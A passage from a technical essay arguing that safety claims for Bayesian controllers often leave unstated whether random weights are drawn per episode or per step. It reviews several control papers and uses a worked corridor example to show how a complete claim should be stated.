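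Wicker and colleagues describe redrawing at every step as common in the literature. Of the six papers on plant models in this sample, only their own two do it, and the other four assume a constant plant. Six papers are far too few to test their remark. Even if they were a random sample, two out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. They are not a random sample, since the two papers that redraw have the same six authors and share a theorem. Three of the other four use Gaussian processes, whose users may have different habits from people who work with Bayesian neural networks.

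### Why authors leave it out

The usual notation for randomised controllers makes the choice without drawing attention to it. An author who writes $u_t \sim \pi(x_t)$ has specified a new sample at every step, and the formula has no place for a draw that persists. Per-episode sampling needs the weights in the notation:

$$w \sim p, \qquad u_t = \pi_w(x_t) \text{ for every } t.$$

Both versions describe a Bayesian controller and give the same distribution over actions in the first state, so an author whose argument concerns a single state has no reason to prefer the longer one.

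Software defaults also determine when the weights are drawn. In the common deep-learning libraries, an active dropout layer draws a new mask every time the program calls it. A control loop that calls the network once per step therefore uses per-step sampling, even though the program contains no explicit instruction to do so. To keep a mask for the whole episode, the programmer has to store it and reapply it at each step.

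In *Dropout MPC*, Syntakas and Vlachos write that dropout uses random trials at each time step, which is correct but leaves out much of the scheme. The planner searches for a good plan by evaluating the same network many times, and if the dropout mask changed with every call, the same plan would get a different score each time. The program therefore draws ten masks at each control step and solves a complete planning problem with each, keeping the mask fixed throughout each simulated plan. It averages the ten first actions, giving more weight to those from plans with better scores. The final action combines 30 per cent of this average with 70 per cent of the action from the network without dropout.

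Research on single predictions doesn't need to distinguish per-episode from per-step sampling, because the two differ only over several steps. Wicker and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier safety analyses of Bayesian models covered only this static behaviour. Applying a formula from those analyses at each step of a control loop means drawing new weights each time, even though the formula looks the same.

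Authors who study an unknown but constant plant may simply see no need to rule out dynamics that change at random at every step, because the idea would seem strange to them.

### Can a careful reader work it out?

When a safety claim is stated as a theorem, its definitions largely determine the probability, even if the prose doesn't specify when the weights are drawn. The definitions in the 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues allow only one reading, and those in the paper by Polevoy and colleagues are a better guide than its prose.

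The sample left out unclear schemes, so being able to identify all 13 doesn't support this reply. The cases in earlier sections are a better test, and some of them count against it. For example, the derivation by Depeweg and colleagues mixes two schemes, and only their algorithm shows which one they used.

Readers also can't tell from definitions what a program did in an experiment, such as how Wicker and colleagues sampled weights in their simulations or how many draws Michelmore and colleagues used for each image.

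Specialists also make mistakes about when the weights are drawn. Wicker and colleagues cite an algorithm as a precedent for redrawing the weights, but it doesn't redraw them during a run. Like Lechner and colleagues before them, Zeng and colleagues summarise the driving experiments without mentioning that the cars took the most likely class. If researchers in the same small field overlook such details, an engineer who reads only the abstract and results probably will too.

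So a careful reader can usually work out which sampling scheme a theorem covers, but often can't tell which one produced a number in a results table or which one runs on the robot. One sentence in the paper could state all three.

### What a complete claim contains

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a good model, although its controller has no random weights. It defines an episode by listing what varies, which is the starting state and the noise in the environment, and adds that the controller is held fixed. It also states that any update to the controller, including further training, would void the certificate.

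For a controller or plant model with random weights, a complete claim needs four more details:

- **The time of the draw.** The weights may last for an episode, a plan, a control step or a solver step. The claim should also say whether successive draws are independent and whether the program rejects any of them.
- **The control rate.** "Every step" means ten draws per second on one machine and 50 on another.
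- **What the program averages.** It may combine actions, class probabilities or predicted states, or act on single draws. If it averages, the number of draws matters.
- **The horizon.** A bound for one planning horizon doesn't cover a whole flight, and a bound for one step doesn't cover two.

The same details matter when the evidence comes from tests. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) certifies a candidate controller if the number of violations in a validation set stays below a limit. If the candidate had random weights, such a test would certify only the sampling scheme that produced the validation runs. (Searching a paper for the word "weight" isn't a reliable shortcut. The "weight update" in this one adjusts how strongly the method penalises risk.)

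The corridor machine from the worked example shows how much the details can change. Suppose that it takes ten steps per second and that its designer publishes this claim:

> The Bayesian controller keeps the machine inside the corridor with probability at least 0.97.

For per-step sampling, the complete version is:

> The controller draws a new weight at every control step, ten times per second, independently of earlier draws, and acts on it without averaging. If the machine starts at 0, the probability that it touches neither wall within two seconds is at least 0.97, taken over the 20 draws in that time.

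For per-episode sampling, the designer has to change the number as well:

The controller draws one weight at the start and uses it, without averaging, at every control step, ten times per second. For a machine that starts at 0, the probability over this single draw of avoiding both walls for two seconds (20 steps) is 0.
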